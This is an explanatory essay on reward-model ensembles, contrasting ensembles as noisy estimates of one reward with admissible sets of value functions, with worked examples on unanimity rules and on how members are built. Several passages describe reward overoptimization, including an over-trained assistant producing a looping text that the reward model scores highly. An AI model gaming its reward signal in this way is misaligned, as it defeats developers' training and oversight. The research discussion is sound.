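# Reward-model ensembles as sets of admissible value functions

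## Reward models, ensembles and sets of utility functions

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives each answer to a prompt a numerical score, which predicts how much people would prefer that answer to the alternatives. Companies use reward models to train AI assistants because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers often train several reward models for the same task. Together, these models are the members of a reward-model ensemble, and two members will sometimes rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders.

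Economists and philosophers use a set of utility functions, which looks much like a reward-model ensemble, to describe a person whose values leave some choices open. Each function assigns a number to every option, and one option counts as better than another only when all the functions agree. Disagreement among the functions represents a choice that the person's values do not settle, rather than an error in the set. Whether disagreement in a reward-model ensemble can be read the same way depends on where each kind of set comes from.

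### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The training data are comparisons. An annotator, a person who labels data, sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Developers collect comparisons instead of grades because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, comparing is often easier and more reliable than assigning a number. To get from comparisons to scores they mostly use the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that people's choices reflect the hidden rewards with some noise:

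P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will pick A about 73 times in 100. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50 times in 100.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers train a reward model. They take a language model, add a small final layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the data. With the scores above, this loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so a surprising label moves the scores more than an expected one. If many annotators compare the same two answers and 73 percent choose A, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds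 B's by log(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1.

A reward model's predictions depend only on the gap between two answers' scores. Adding 10 to both scores changes no prediction, so a score of 12 means nothing by itself. Two members of an ensemble can give very different scores and still rank every pair of answers identically, so they disagree only when they rank the same two answers differently.

Developers use the finished scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the assistant generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score, even if it leads by only 0.01. In reinforcement learning, the score serves as the reward, so training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original assistant.

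Scalar scores cannot show why the fitted gap between two answers is zero. Annotators may find the answers equally good and pick at random. They may also be split into two camps of equal size with strong and opposite views, or be unable to rank the answers at all and pick one because the form requires it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a scalar reward cannot represent a "preferential gap", a pair of options where a person neither prefers one nor likes both equally. The paper cites experiments in which people had such gaps, and concludes that utility functions are at best approximate representations of what people prefer.

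### Ensembles and posterior samples

An ensemble gives developers some idea of how far to trust a score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. They were concerned with overoptimization, in which further training keeps raising the score after the answers have stopped getting better. Besides averaging the members' scores, they tried taking the lowest score any member gave and, separately, subtracting from the average a penalty that grows with the variance between members. Both of these cautious rules discount a high score that the other members do not share as a probable mistake, and in best-of-n sampling they practically eliminated overoptimization. Mistakes were clearly defined in this experiment because a larger reward model stood in for the human judges and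 supplied the true scores.

Bayesian statistics has a more exact version of the same idea. Updating a probability distribution over possible reward functions on the comparisons gives a posterior distribution over the functions that fit the data, and each function drawn from it is a posterior sample. If seven of ten annotators chose answer A over answer B, and every value of the probability of choosing A was equally likely beforehand, about 11 percent of posterior samples rank B above A, because ten labels are too few to rule out that ranking. Differences that come from limited data or from chance in training are called estimation noise.

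### Preferences with gaps

Standard utility theory assumes completeness: for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to the standard one without that assumption. People break all the axioms of utility theory in practice, but Aumann found completeness alone "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, even as a demand on an ideally rational person. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote the remark and give the modern definition. A set U of functions represents a person's preferences when

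x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

A set of utility functions is an admissible set if each function in it counts as a permissible way to rank the options. The unanimity rule ranks neither of two options above the other if two functions in the set rank them in opposite orders. Such a pair is called an undecided comparison.

An undecided comparison is easy to confuse with indifference, and philosophers separate the two with the small-improvement test. The usual case is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his mother. He finds neither option better. Now improve one of them slightly: he learns that he could contribute a little more to the fight than he had thought. If the two options had been exactly equal, the improvement would tip the balance and he ought to enlist. Wang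 (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that the student would still have no preference, so the options were never equal. They are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. Two utility functions with invented numbers reproduce the pattern:

| Option | Function giving more weight to the war | Function giving more weight to his mother |
|---|---|---|
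| Join the Free French | 5 | 2 |
| Join, with a slightly larger contribution | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Stay with his mother | 3 | 4 |

Both functions rank the improved version of joining above the plain one. They rank joining and staying in opposite orders, and the improvement doesn't change that. If both had given joining and staying the same number, both would rank the improved version above staying, as they should under indifference.

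The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two main objections to the argument. Some philosophers hold that one option is better or the two are equal, but we don't know which. Others, most prominently John Broome, hold that it is vague which relation obtains, just as it can be vague whether a man is bald. Wang replies to the first group that the student's choice would stay hard even if he could predict exactly what he would achieve at the front and how his mother would fare. This removes ignorance of the facts but not of the right weights, so somebody who thinks there are right weights can still say that the student mistakes "I cannot tell that enlisting is now better" for "enlisting is not better".

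The objection matters a good deal for reward models, because ordinary estimation noise passes the small-improvement test too. If we correct a misplaced comma in answer A from the ten-annotator example, every sensible reward function ranks the corrected answer above the original, but some posterior samples still rank B above both. We can use the test to rule out indifference, but not to determine whether a conflict comes from values or from missing information.

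The best-known result on when a set of functions can represent preferences with gaps is a theorem that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004. McCarthy and colleagues restate it in general terms. It covers preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Besides basic consistency, the preferences must satisfy independence and continuity, but a person need not be able to compare every pair of lotteries. Independence means that one lottery is at least as good as another if and only if it remains so after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Continuity means that a ranking that holds all along two converging sequences of lotteries also holds at their limits. If the outcomes form a compact space and these conditions hold, there is a set of continuous utility functions whose expected values reproduce the preferences exactly under the unanimity rule.

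However, different sets of functions can give the same verdicts. For example, adding the average of two functions already in a set changes no verdict, because if both functions rank one option above another, their average does too. So a function's being in the set doesn't prove that anyone holds the view it expresses.

A set of this kind also needs a rule for choosing. The philosopher Isaac Levi, in *Hard Choices* (1986), called an option admissible if at least one permissible function ranks it first. Of the student's three options, staying and the improved version of joining are admissible, but the plain version of joining is not, because no function ranks it first. Amartya Sen's rule of maximization, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is looser and permits any option unless another is better. Suppose the functions disagree about which option comes first but all rank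 a compromise second. Sen's rule permits the compromise because no other option beats it on every function, while Levi's rule excludes it because no function ranks it first.

### Several permissible orderings

The mathematics does not explain why more than one function should be permissible. In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) offer an account based on what people ought to prefer. One item is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it, that is, if it ranks higher in every permissible preference ordering. Two items are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them level, and incommensurable if permissible orderings rank them differently. Incommensurability usually arises because the items do well on different criteria and there is no fixed way to weigh one criterion against another. For example, one person may judge Einstein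 a greater genius than Bach by giving more weight to science, and another may judge the reverse by giving more weight to music, without either being mistaken. But not every weighting is permissible, and Hájek and Rabinowicz take Einstein to have been a greater genius than Salieri on every weighting that is.

Incommensurability on this account comes in degrees. If nearly all permissible orderings rank A above B, then A is "almost better" than B, and Hájek and Rabinowicz measure the degree by the share of orderings that agree. Majority rankings can form a cycle, which matters to anyone who plans to count the votes of ensemble members. Suppose there are four options and three permissible orderings, best first: R Q P S, then Q P S R, then P S R Q. Two of the three put Q above P, two put R above Q, and two put S above R. A chain of majorities therefore leads from P up to S, even though all three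 orderings put P above S. With more options, the majority at each step can be arbitrarily close to unanimity, and the chain can still end at an option that every ordering ranks below the first. Unanimous rankings cannot form such a cycle, as long as each ordering is itself consistent.

Hájek and Rabinowicz built the account to answer a paradox in population ethics, where a series of apparent improvements leads from a population with excellent lives to a vast one with lives barely worth living. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call it a step forward but argue that it escapes the paradox only with serious drawbacks. Even if the account fails in this application, its definition of incommensurability as disagreement between permissible orderings can still be accepted.

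### Ignorance of a target, or no single target

An ensemble and an admissible set can consist of the same functions, and the formalism does not specify what they represent. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets the functions as tastes that a decision maker is unsure of having in the future, and also mentions cases in economics where the "decision maker" is really several agents with a function each. Hájek and Rabinowicz point out that philosophers who favour vagueness can adopt their model and treat each ordering as one way of making a vague word precise. In the general version of the model, they attach weights to sets of orderings. These weights obey the laws of probability, as a posterior over reward functions does, but they measure how much consideration the orderings deserve, whereas a posterior measures how likely a reward function is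 to be the correct one.

The difference is clearer with more data. Suppose that 1,000 annotators compare the two answers and 700 choose A, the same proportion as before. Almost no posterior samples now rank B above A, because there is very little doubt that most annotators choose A. Some of the 300 people who chose B may have misread an answer. But if others had good reasons and would choose B again knowing every relevant fact, that is value plurality, and the comparison should count as undecided even though the samples are nearly unanimous. Conversely, on a prompt unlike anything in the training data, ensemble members may disagree about two answers that every informed person would rank the same way.

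Wang suggests that AI agents could use an ensemble to recognise hard choices, which treats conflicts between its members as conflicts of value. But ensembles are usually trained by fitting every member to one hidden reward, so the members are estimates of a single target and their conflicts reflect uncertainty about it. With an admissible set, there is no single target to estimate. Members can conflict over the same two answers for either reason, so we need evidence beyond the conflict itself to tell which kind of set an ensemble is.

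## Treating an ensemble as a set of permissible rankings

A developer could design an ensemble to be an admissible set by giving its members different but defensible weightings of what matters, instead of training them all to estimate one hidden reward. The philosopher Wang proposed this in the paper on hard choices, presented at a 2026 conference on fairness in computing. The proposal addresses the problem that most AI agents with several objectives either rank one option above the other or score the two as exactly equal, so they cannot tell when a choice is hard.

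### Why Pareto optimisation and entropy miss hard choices

Wang's example is a self-driving car. Its planner scores each possible path with a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, and takes the path with the best total. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgment about risk. Once the weights are fixed, the planner can only rank one path above another or treat them as exactly tied, even when its owner would find the choice hard.

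Pareto optimisation needs no fixed weights. It discards an option if another does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one, and keeps the rest. Wang describes a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States. They recorded deaths, regional inequality and transport distance under each policy, discarded policies by this rule, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

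Pareto optimisation works as a first filter, but it lets through too many options that don't present hard choices. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake are both Pareto optimal if the pleasure of cake is one of the objectives, yet choosing between them is easy. Pareto optimisation also does not distinguish indifference from an inability to rank the options. Three apples and four oranges can be Pareto optimal alongside one apple and seven oranges, whether a shopper is equally happy with either bundle or cannot rank them.

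Policy entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads probability over its options. With two options, it is 1 bit at 50/50 and about 0.47 bits at 90/10. High entropy could mean that the agent finds the choice hard, but Wang objects that an agent also spreads its probability evenly when it lacks information or when the options are equally good. A chatbot can say that a choice is hard, but Wang regards this as predicting what people would say about the choice, not weighing the objectives.

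### Several weightings and a unanimity rule

Wang proposes instead a set of reward models that differ only in how they weight the objectives. Each weighting is one permissible way to trade off the objectives, in the sense of Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare permissible orderings to the members of a jury. Most ensembles vote or average, but Wang's would require unanimity. If all the models rank the same option first, the agent prefers it. If they all score the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If they conflict, the choice is hard. For a traveller deciding between Lisbon and Barcelona, one model might give slightly more weight to Lisbon's low prices and another to Barcelona's architecture. Wang did not build such a system and expects it would be slower and more expensive than a single model.

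Suppose someone asks an assistant for feedback on a weak short story. Answer A scores 8 for candour and 4 for kindness, and answer B scores 4 for candour and 8 for kindness. The ensemble has two members. The candour-leaning member weights candour at 0.6 and kindness at 0.4, and the kindness-leaning member reverses these weights.

| Answer | Candour, kindness | Candour-leaning member | Kindness-leaning member |
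|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| A, slightly more candid | 8.5, 4 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| A, much more candid | 11, 4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| B | 4, 8 | 5.6 | 6.4 |

The members disagree about which of A and B is better, and they still disagree when A becomes slightly more candid, so the ensemble passes the small-improvement test. When A's candour reaches 10, the kindness-leaning member scores the two answers equally, and above that, for example at 11, both members prefer A. Both prefer B when A's candour is below about 6.7. Between 6.7 and 10, the comparison is undecided.

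The width of that region depends on how far apart the weights are. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and their reverse, A would need more than 13.3 for candour to win unanimously. With 0.55 and 0.45, it would need only 8.9. If the developer reduces the spread to zero, only exact ties are undecided and the agent is an ordinary optimiser again. If the developer allows every weighting, including those that ignore one objective, unanimity becomes the Pareto test, and the choice between cake and the Holocaust is "hard" again. So the ensemble improves on Pareto optimisation only if somebody has already excluded the absurd weightings and kept the reasonable ones.

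Wang gives no method for doing this. In *Choice and Foreknowledge*, a chapter of *Hard Choices*, Levi derives the permissible ways of evaluating options from the combined limits set by an agent's value commitments. On this account, the limits of the set should reflect those commitments, but a developer still has to turn them into numbers.

Data about people's choices will not show which trade-offs are permissible, for a reason Wang gives in criticising other methods. Someone who picks Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and come to prefer Lisbon after thinking it over. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases. Wang also considers letting annotators mark two options as incommensurable, but doubts that enough of them could distinguish this from indifference or uncertainty. These objections apply to the ensemble too, because its designers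 need to know which trade-offs are permissible before they can choose its members.

### The same conflicts from noisy estimates

Engineers already have methods for acting under uncertain weights. In robust optimisation, for instance, they take a range of possible weights and usually look for the option that does best under the least favourable weights in that range. Wang distinguishes the ensemble from this method first because it is a list of precise weightings rather than a continuous range. The second difference is that robust optimisation rests on the premise that one weighting is correct but unknown, whereas the ensemble's premise is that no single weighting is correct, even when nothing is uncertain.

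When scores are weighted sums, requiring the two members to agree gives the same rankings of pairs as requiring agreement across the whole range of weightings from 0.4 to 0.6. The gap between the scores of A and B changes linearly as weight moves from candour to kindness, so if both members rank A above B, every weighting between theirs does too. The remaining difference between a range and a list is the assumption about whether a correct weighting exists.

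Epistemicists think that there is a fact about how the options in a hard choice compare, and that the choice is hard because we don't know it. *Parity versus Ignorance* describes this ignorance as irresolvable, and notes that philosophers often mention epistemicism but rarely defend it. Wang calls it a minority position and disagrees with it, but doesn't argue against it. Ruth Chang's 2017 article *Hard Choices* (not Levi's book of the same title) also rejects ignorance as the explanation of the standard cases. Chang instead considers the options "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

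The closest Wang comes to an argument is a thought experiment about ethics experts who agree on all the relevant values, are certain about them, and are certain that no single set of precise weights is correct. An AI agent that finds one option better then departs from the experts' view, even though they have no disagreement or uncertainty for it to resolve. This shows what value plurality would be, as distinct from moral disagreement and moral uncertainty. But Wang stipulates that several weightings are permissible, which is the point in dispute, and an epistemicist will reply that the experts are certain of something false.

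Suppose the epistemicist is right about the short story, and the correct weights for candour and kindness are 0.5 and 0.5. The two members are then noisy estimates, each off by 0.1 in opposite directions. On the correct weights, A and B tie at 6, and the slightly more candid version of A is better than both at 6.25. But the members' scores in the table are unchanged, so they still disagree about whether A or its slightly more candid version is better than B, and still agree when A's candour is 11. The ensemble therefore passes the small-improvement test even though A and B are equally good, so passing the test does not prove plurality. And whenever A's candour is between 8 and 10, A is better than B but the unanimity rule fails to rank it higher.

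Philosophers use the small-improvement test to ask a person for a considered judgment, but an ensemble passes it whenever its members differ enough, whatever the cause. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that even when applied to people, the test cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness.

The ensemble also represents indifference poorly. Its two members weight candour and kindness differently, so they can both score two answers as equal only if the answers match on both qualities. If the shopper who is indifferent between the two bundles of fruit has weights of 0.6 for apples and 0.4 for oranges, both bundles score 3.4. Two estimates of those weights, one slightly too high on apples and one slightly too low, will rank the bundles in opposite orders. The ensemble therefore represents this shopper in the same way as the one who cannot rank the bundles. Wang faulted Pareto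 optimisation for the same confusion.

Conflicts that reflect plurality call for different decisions from those that reflect incurable ignorance, even though more data would not end the conflict in either case. If 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6 are equally likely to be the correct weights, it makes sense to average them and choose the slightly more candid A, which has the higher expected score. But if both weightings are permissible, their average is only one more permissible weighting, and there is no more reason to use it than the others.

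### How strict unanimity behaves

Unanimity has the advantage of depending only on the gaps between each member's own scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that members can add different constants to all their scores for a prompt, for reasons unrelated to quality. Each member's constant cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. If we add 3 to both of the kindness-leaning member's scores, it still ranks B above A, and the comparison is still undecided.

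Taking the lowest score any member gives is less safe, because adding a constant to one member's scores can change the winner. In the example, A and B tie at 5.6 under this rule. If we add 3 to the kindness-leaning member's scores, the candour-leaning member gives both lowest scores, 6.4 for A and 5.6 for B, so A wins. B would win if we added the 3 to the candour-leaning member's scores instead. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this with a small training penalty that pushes the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

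Ensemble members can also appear to disagree because their scores are offset by different constants. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that these offsets raise the variance of the members' scores without changing which answer has the highest average. The variance can therefore be large even when the members rank all the answers identically.

One way to compare two responses is to rank A above B only if A's lowest score from any member exceeds B's highest. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, calls this interval dominance and shows that it can rule out fewer options than member-by-member comparison does. For example, with 3 added to the kindness-leaning member's scores, the much more candid A ranges from 8.2 to 9.8 and B from 5.6 to 9.4. Interval dominance does not rank A above B because these ranges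 overlap, even though both members score A higher.

Unanimity becomes harder to reach as the ensemble grows, because a new member can break a unanimous ranking but can't create one where the existing members conflict. This is appropriate if each member represents a permissible view, since a new view may show that a ranking was never compulsory. But it is perverse if the members are estimates of a single target, because more estimates should leave us better informed.

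Suppose each member independently errs on 10 percent of clear comparisons, those on which every informed person would agree. All members of a five-member ensemble will rank correctly on 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of these comparisons, and all members of a 20-member ensemble on only 12 percent. The members conflict on nearly all the rest, so an assistant using 20 members would treat about 88 percent of clear comparisons as hard. A simple majority of five members would get 99 percent of them right.

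The obvious fix is to require near-unanimity instead of unanimity. If only 17 of the 20 members have to agree, the share of clear comparisons that the ensemble ranks correctly rises to 87 percent. But near-unanimous rankings can form a cycle, as the majority rankings of Hájek and Rabinowicz did. In a cycle of six options, a member with a consistent ordering can agree with at most five of the six rankings. Twenty members therefore supply at most 100 votes, and the cycle would need 102, which is 17 for each ranking. A cycle of seven options is possible because it needs 119 votes and 120 are available. Best-of-n sampling often compares far more than seven answers, so a threshold of 17 doesn't guarantee consistent rankings.

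Real members don't err independently. Those that share training data tend to make the same mistakes, so unanimity is more common than these figures suggest, but it is also weaker evidence that a ranking is correct. Members can also agree with each other and still disagree with people. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proves that a reward model that has to score answers from a fixed list of features, instead of giving each answer its own score, can rank B above A even when every annotator prefers A. Several models with the same features and data could all rank B above A in this way, and the unanimity rule would then accept that ranking.

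Strict unanimity also ignores how strongly the members disagree. When A's candour is 9.9, the candour-leaning member scores A 1.94 higher than B and the kindness-leaning member scores B 0.04 higher than A, so the comparison is still undecided. If the members are estimates, a gap of 0.04 could easily be an accident of training, and a trivial error in one member can cancel a clear ranking by another.

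With three or more options, the developer also has to choose between Sen's rule and Levi's, which treat compromises differently. Suppose one member scores three answers 10, 0 and 4, and the other scores them 0, 10 and 4. Sen's rule permits the third answer, a compromise, but Levi's rule excludes it because neither member ranks it first.

Troffaes, writing about people who can put only upper and lower bounds on a probability, gives a reason to prefer Levi's rule. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two answers gives an expected score of 5 under each member, compared with 4 for the compromise. Levi's rule never selects an option that a random choice among the others beats under every member. The argument carries over to reward models only if their scores measure what a gamble between answers is worth. Bradley–Terry scores are fitted to how often people choose one answer over another,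 and somebody who wants feedback on a story may reasonably prefer the compromise to a coin toss between brutal and flattering feedback.

Which answers Levi's rule allows also depends on which weightings the developer included. If the compromise scored 6 with both members, the coin toss would no longer beat it, but neither member would rank it first. A member halfway between the two would score the answers 5, 5 and 6 and rank the compromise first. Adding this member would change no unanimous ranking, but Levi's rule would now allow the compromise. Troffaes avoids the problem by using sets that contain every mixture of their members. For such sets, the two rules allow the same options when there are only two options, or when random choices between options are allowed. A developer with five or ten members who adopts Levi's rule has to decide whether the weightings between them also count.

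### Rules that always produce a ranking

Most work on reward-model ensembles does not use unanimity. It combines the members' scores into a single number, usually with one of the three rules that Coste and colleagues tried: the mean, the worst case, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues used a close relative of the last rule that subtracts the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Applied to the two answers about the short story, the rules give these scores:

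| Rule | A | A, slightly more candid | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.00 | 6.25 | 6.00 |
| Worst case | 5.60 | 5.80 | 5.60 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 5.60 | 5.80 | 5.60 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 5.92 | 6.15 | 5.92 |

With only two members, the mean minus the standard deviation always equals the lower score. Under every rule, A and B tie, and the small improvement breaks the tie. Giving each answer a single score restores a complete ranking, so an agent that uses any of these rules is again the kind of optimiser Wang criticised, regardless of how its members' weights were set.

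Coste and colleagues wanted a complete ranking because they were guarding against overoptimization. A single very high score from a faulty member can raise the mean, so the mean gives only weak protection. The worst-case rule protects the assistant as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer, but it can be too cautious. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. But with noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimization.

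In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented overoptimization only when the researchers added a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for drifting from the original assistant. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance. Eisenstein and colleagues, who trained on human preference data for two of their three tasks, found the worst-case rule worse than the alternatives.

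This line of work treats disagreement as error about a single target. Coste and colleagues note that human annotators often disagree on about 25 percent of comparisons. To imitate this, they flipped 25 percent of the labels from their "gold" reward model, so every flipped label was an error by construction. Later papers also assume a single target. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trains ten reward models and uses the variance of their scores to measure uncertainty. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses a worst-case rule and treats each member as an independent estimate of the "ground truth reward". The experiments support cautious rules where a correct ranking exists and members sometimes get it wrong, but they don't test members that disagree because each represents a permissible view.

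When an ensemble represents a set of permissible views, cautious rules can favour an answer that no member ranks first. If the short-story example had a third answer, moderately candid and moderately kind, that scored 5.95 with both members, its average would be lower than that of A or B, but its variance would be zero. The worst-case rule and both penalised rules would rank it first, although the candour-leaning member scores A higher and the kindness-leaning member scores B higher. This is a sensible precaution if the spread in A's and B's scores is a sign of error. But if the spread reflects a real difference in values, the rules penalise answers that favour one value over the other, and an assistant trained with them would drift towards answers on which the members' scores differ least.

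In one of Troffaes's examples, the worst-case rule even selects an option that is never best. The options are bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28 and 70 percent. They can stand in for answers if we treat their payoffs under heads and tails as scores on two objectives. The worst-case rule picks a bet that pays 2.35 either way. For every chance of heads in that range, some other bet has a higher expected payoff. Choosing between two of the other bets at random, with probabilities of 20 and 80 percent, guarantees an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands.

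## What makes ensemble members disagree

Wang's ensemble needs members with deliberately different weightings, but developers rarely build ensembles that way. They train every member on the same labels and introduce differences randomly, for example by changing the seed. A conflict between members can mean different things depending on which parts of training the developer randomized.

### How developers produce members

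A reward model consists of a backbone, which is a pretrained language model that turns the text into a long list of numbers, and a head, which is a final layer that computes the score from those numbers. The common methods of building an ensemble vary different parts of the model.

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| New fine-tuning seeds | The head's starting values, the order of the data | The pretrained model, all labels |
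| Resampled data | Which comparisons a member learns from | The pretrained model, the pool of labels |
| New pretraining runs | Every weight in the starting model | All labels, and usually the pretraining text |
| Several heads | The final layer | The backbone, all labels |
| Low-rank adapters | A small correction to the backbone | The backbone's original weights, all labels |
| Dropout | Which internal values are off during scoring | One set of trained weights |
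| Laplace approximation | Weights drawn from around the best fit | The best fit, all labels |

Changing the seed is the simplest method, and Coste and colleagues made their five members this way. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, also resampled the data. For each member, they gave every comparison a weight of either 2 or 0 with equal probability, so the member learned from a random half of the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the pretraining itself with new seeds.

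Training several large models takes a lot of compute, so many developers put several heads on one backbone instead. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three linear heads on a shared backbone with three complete reward models. Policies trained against each ensemble with reinforcement learning received similar scores from a larger reward model that stood in for human judges, and the heads needed one pass through the data instead of three.

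A low-rank adapter keeps a weight matrix in the backbone fixed and adds to it the product of two much thinner matrices. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 33,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 4.2 million in the matrix itself. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments with best-of-n sampling in which ensembles of adapters did about as well as ensembles of full models, while ensembles of final layers helped less. It also cites researchers who found the members of adapter ensembles too similar and added a training penalty to make them differ more. With such a penalty, the developer partly chooses how much the members disagree.

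Two of the methods need only one trained model. With dropout, the developer scores the same answer many times, switching off a random selection of internal values each time, and treats the scores as an ensemble. The Laplace approximation treats the posterior distribution over the model's weights as a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting weights. Its covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from the best fit. If changing a weight barely affects the loss, the data hardly constrain that weight, and its value varies widely between posterior samples. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the approximation for preference learning. Yang and colleagues applied it to the adapter weights of a reward model and left the backbone fixed.

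Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, restrict the posterior further. They record a model's weights during a short training run, find the few directions in which the weights moved most, and infer a posterior over only those directions, updating it after each new comparison. They can then draw any number of ensemble members from this posterior without more training. On simulated control tasks, their method was at least as good as four established methods, including ensembles and dropout, at learning from few comparisons and at producing calibrated probabilities.

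Whichever method a developer uses, every member fits labels pooled from all the annotators. Even resampling gives each member a random mixture of everybody's labels rather than the labels of one group. All the members are therefore estimates of the same function, the one that best predicts the pooled choices.

### A pair on which people split 60/40

Suppose n annotators compare the same two answers, and 60 percent choose A. Let d be the margin, A's score minus B's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-likelihood of the labels is

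n × [0.6 log σ(d) + 0.4 log(1 − σ(d))].

The slope of the log-likelihood is n × (0.6 − σ(d)), which is zero when σ(d) = 0.6. The best-fitting margin is therefore log(0.6 / 0.4) = log 1.5 ≈ 0.405, however many annotators there are. The curvature at that point is 0.6 × 0.4 × n = 0.24n. Ignoring any prior, the Laplace approximation gives a Gaussian posterior centred on 0.405 with a standard deviation of 1/√(0.24n). A posterior sample ranks B above A if its margin is below zero.

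| Labels on the pair | Standard deviation of the margin | Posterior samples that favour B | People who favour B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 26.5% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 2.4% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | practically 0% | 40% |

With ten labels, the exact calculation gives 27 percent, using the same flat prior as the earlier seven-out-of-ten example. An ensemble of five posterior samples would contain a conflict 78 percent of the time with ten labels, 11 percent with 100, and almost never with 10,000. With 10,000 labels, the unanimity rule would therefore rank A above B, although two in five people still prefer B.

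Resampling behaves similarly. With 1,000 labels and Gleave and Irving's weights, the share of a member's data that favours A averages 60 percent, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. That share would have to fall more than six standard deviations below the average for the data to favour B. New seeds alone produce even less disagreement. The loss for a single pair has only one minimum, so every member that finishes training reaches a margin of 0.405 and ranks A first, even with only ten labels.

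Ensemble members can disagree about a pair even when it has many labels, if opinion is almost evenly divided. With a 51/49 split, 42 percent of posterior samples favour the minority answer after 100 labels, and about 2 percent still do after 10,000. If the observed split is exactly even, half the samples favour each answer however many labels there are, whether the split comes from two opposed camps or from indifference. With a 90/10 split, fewer than 2 percent of samples favour the minority answer after only ten labels, even if the minority's view is permissible. Disagreement in this example indicates scarce labels or a near-tie in pooled opinion, and neither is the same as value plurality.

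Some methods remove the split among people on purpose. In active learning, a developer uses the current ensemble to decide which comparisons to send to annotators next. Zhou and Biyik select the comparison with the largest information gain:

information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of each sample's prediction

Entropy is 1 bit for an even split and 0 for a certain outcome. After 10,000 labels, every posterior sample predicts that about 60 percent of people will choose A, so both terms are 0.97 bits and their difference, the information gain, is practically zero. This is sensible if the goal is to learn the pooled share, since another label would hardly change the estimate. But a comparison on which people remain deeply divided then gets the same near-zero gain as one on which they all agree.

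### When disagreement persists

The single-pair example leaves out generalisation. In practice a pair often has only one label, and a reward model learns about it mainly from other pairs. The number n is then better understood as the amount of evidence the whole dataset provides about the margin. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, gives the formula for a linear head. Each labelled pair adds evidence only about the ways in which its two answers differ, with weight σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which was 0.24 in the example. The margin between two new answers is therefore well determined only if many training pairs differed in the same way.

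Ensemble members often disagree on unfamiliar inputs, including some where no values are at stake. Yang and colleagues give an example from an assistant that had been through too much reinforcement learning. Asked for a company that gives back to its community, it produced a loop of phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality. The reward model scored this text at 7.1, while the larger model standing in for human judges scored it at −0.9. In best-of-n sampling, their Laplace posterior became more uncertain as n grew and the selected answers moved away from the training data. Uncertainty is appropriate for such text, but no admissible value function ranks it highly.

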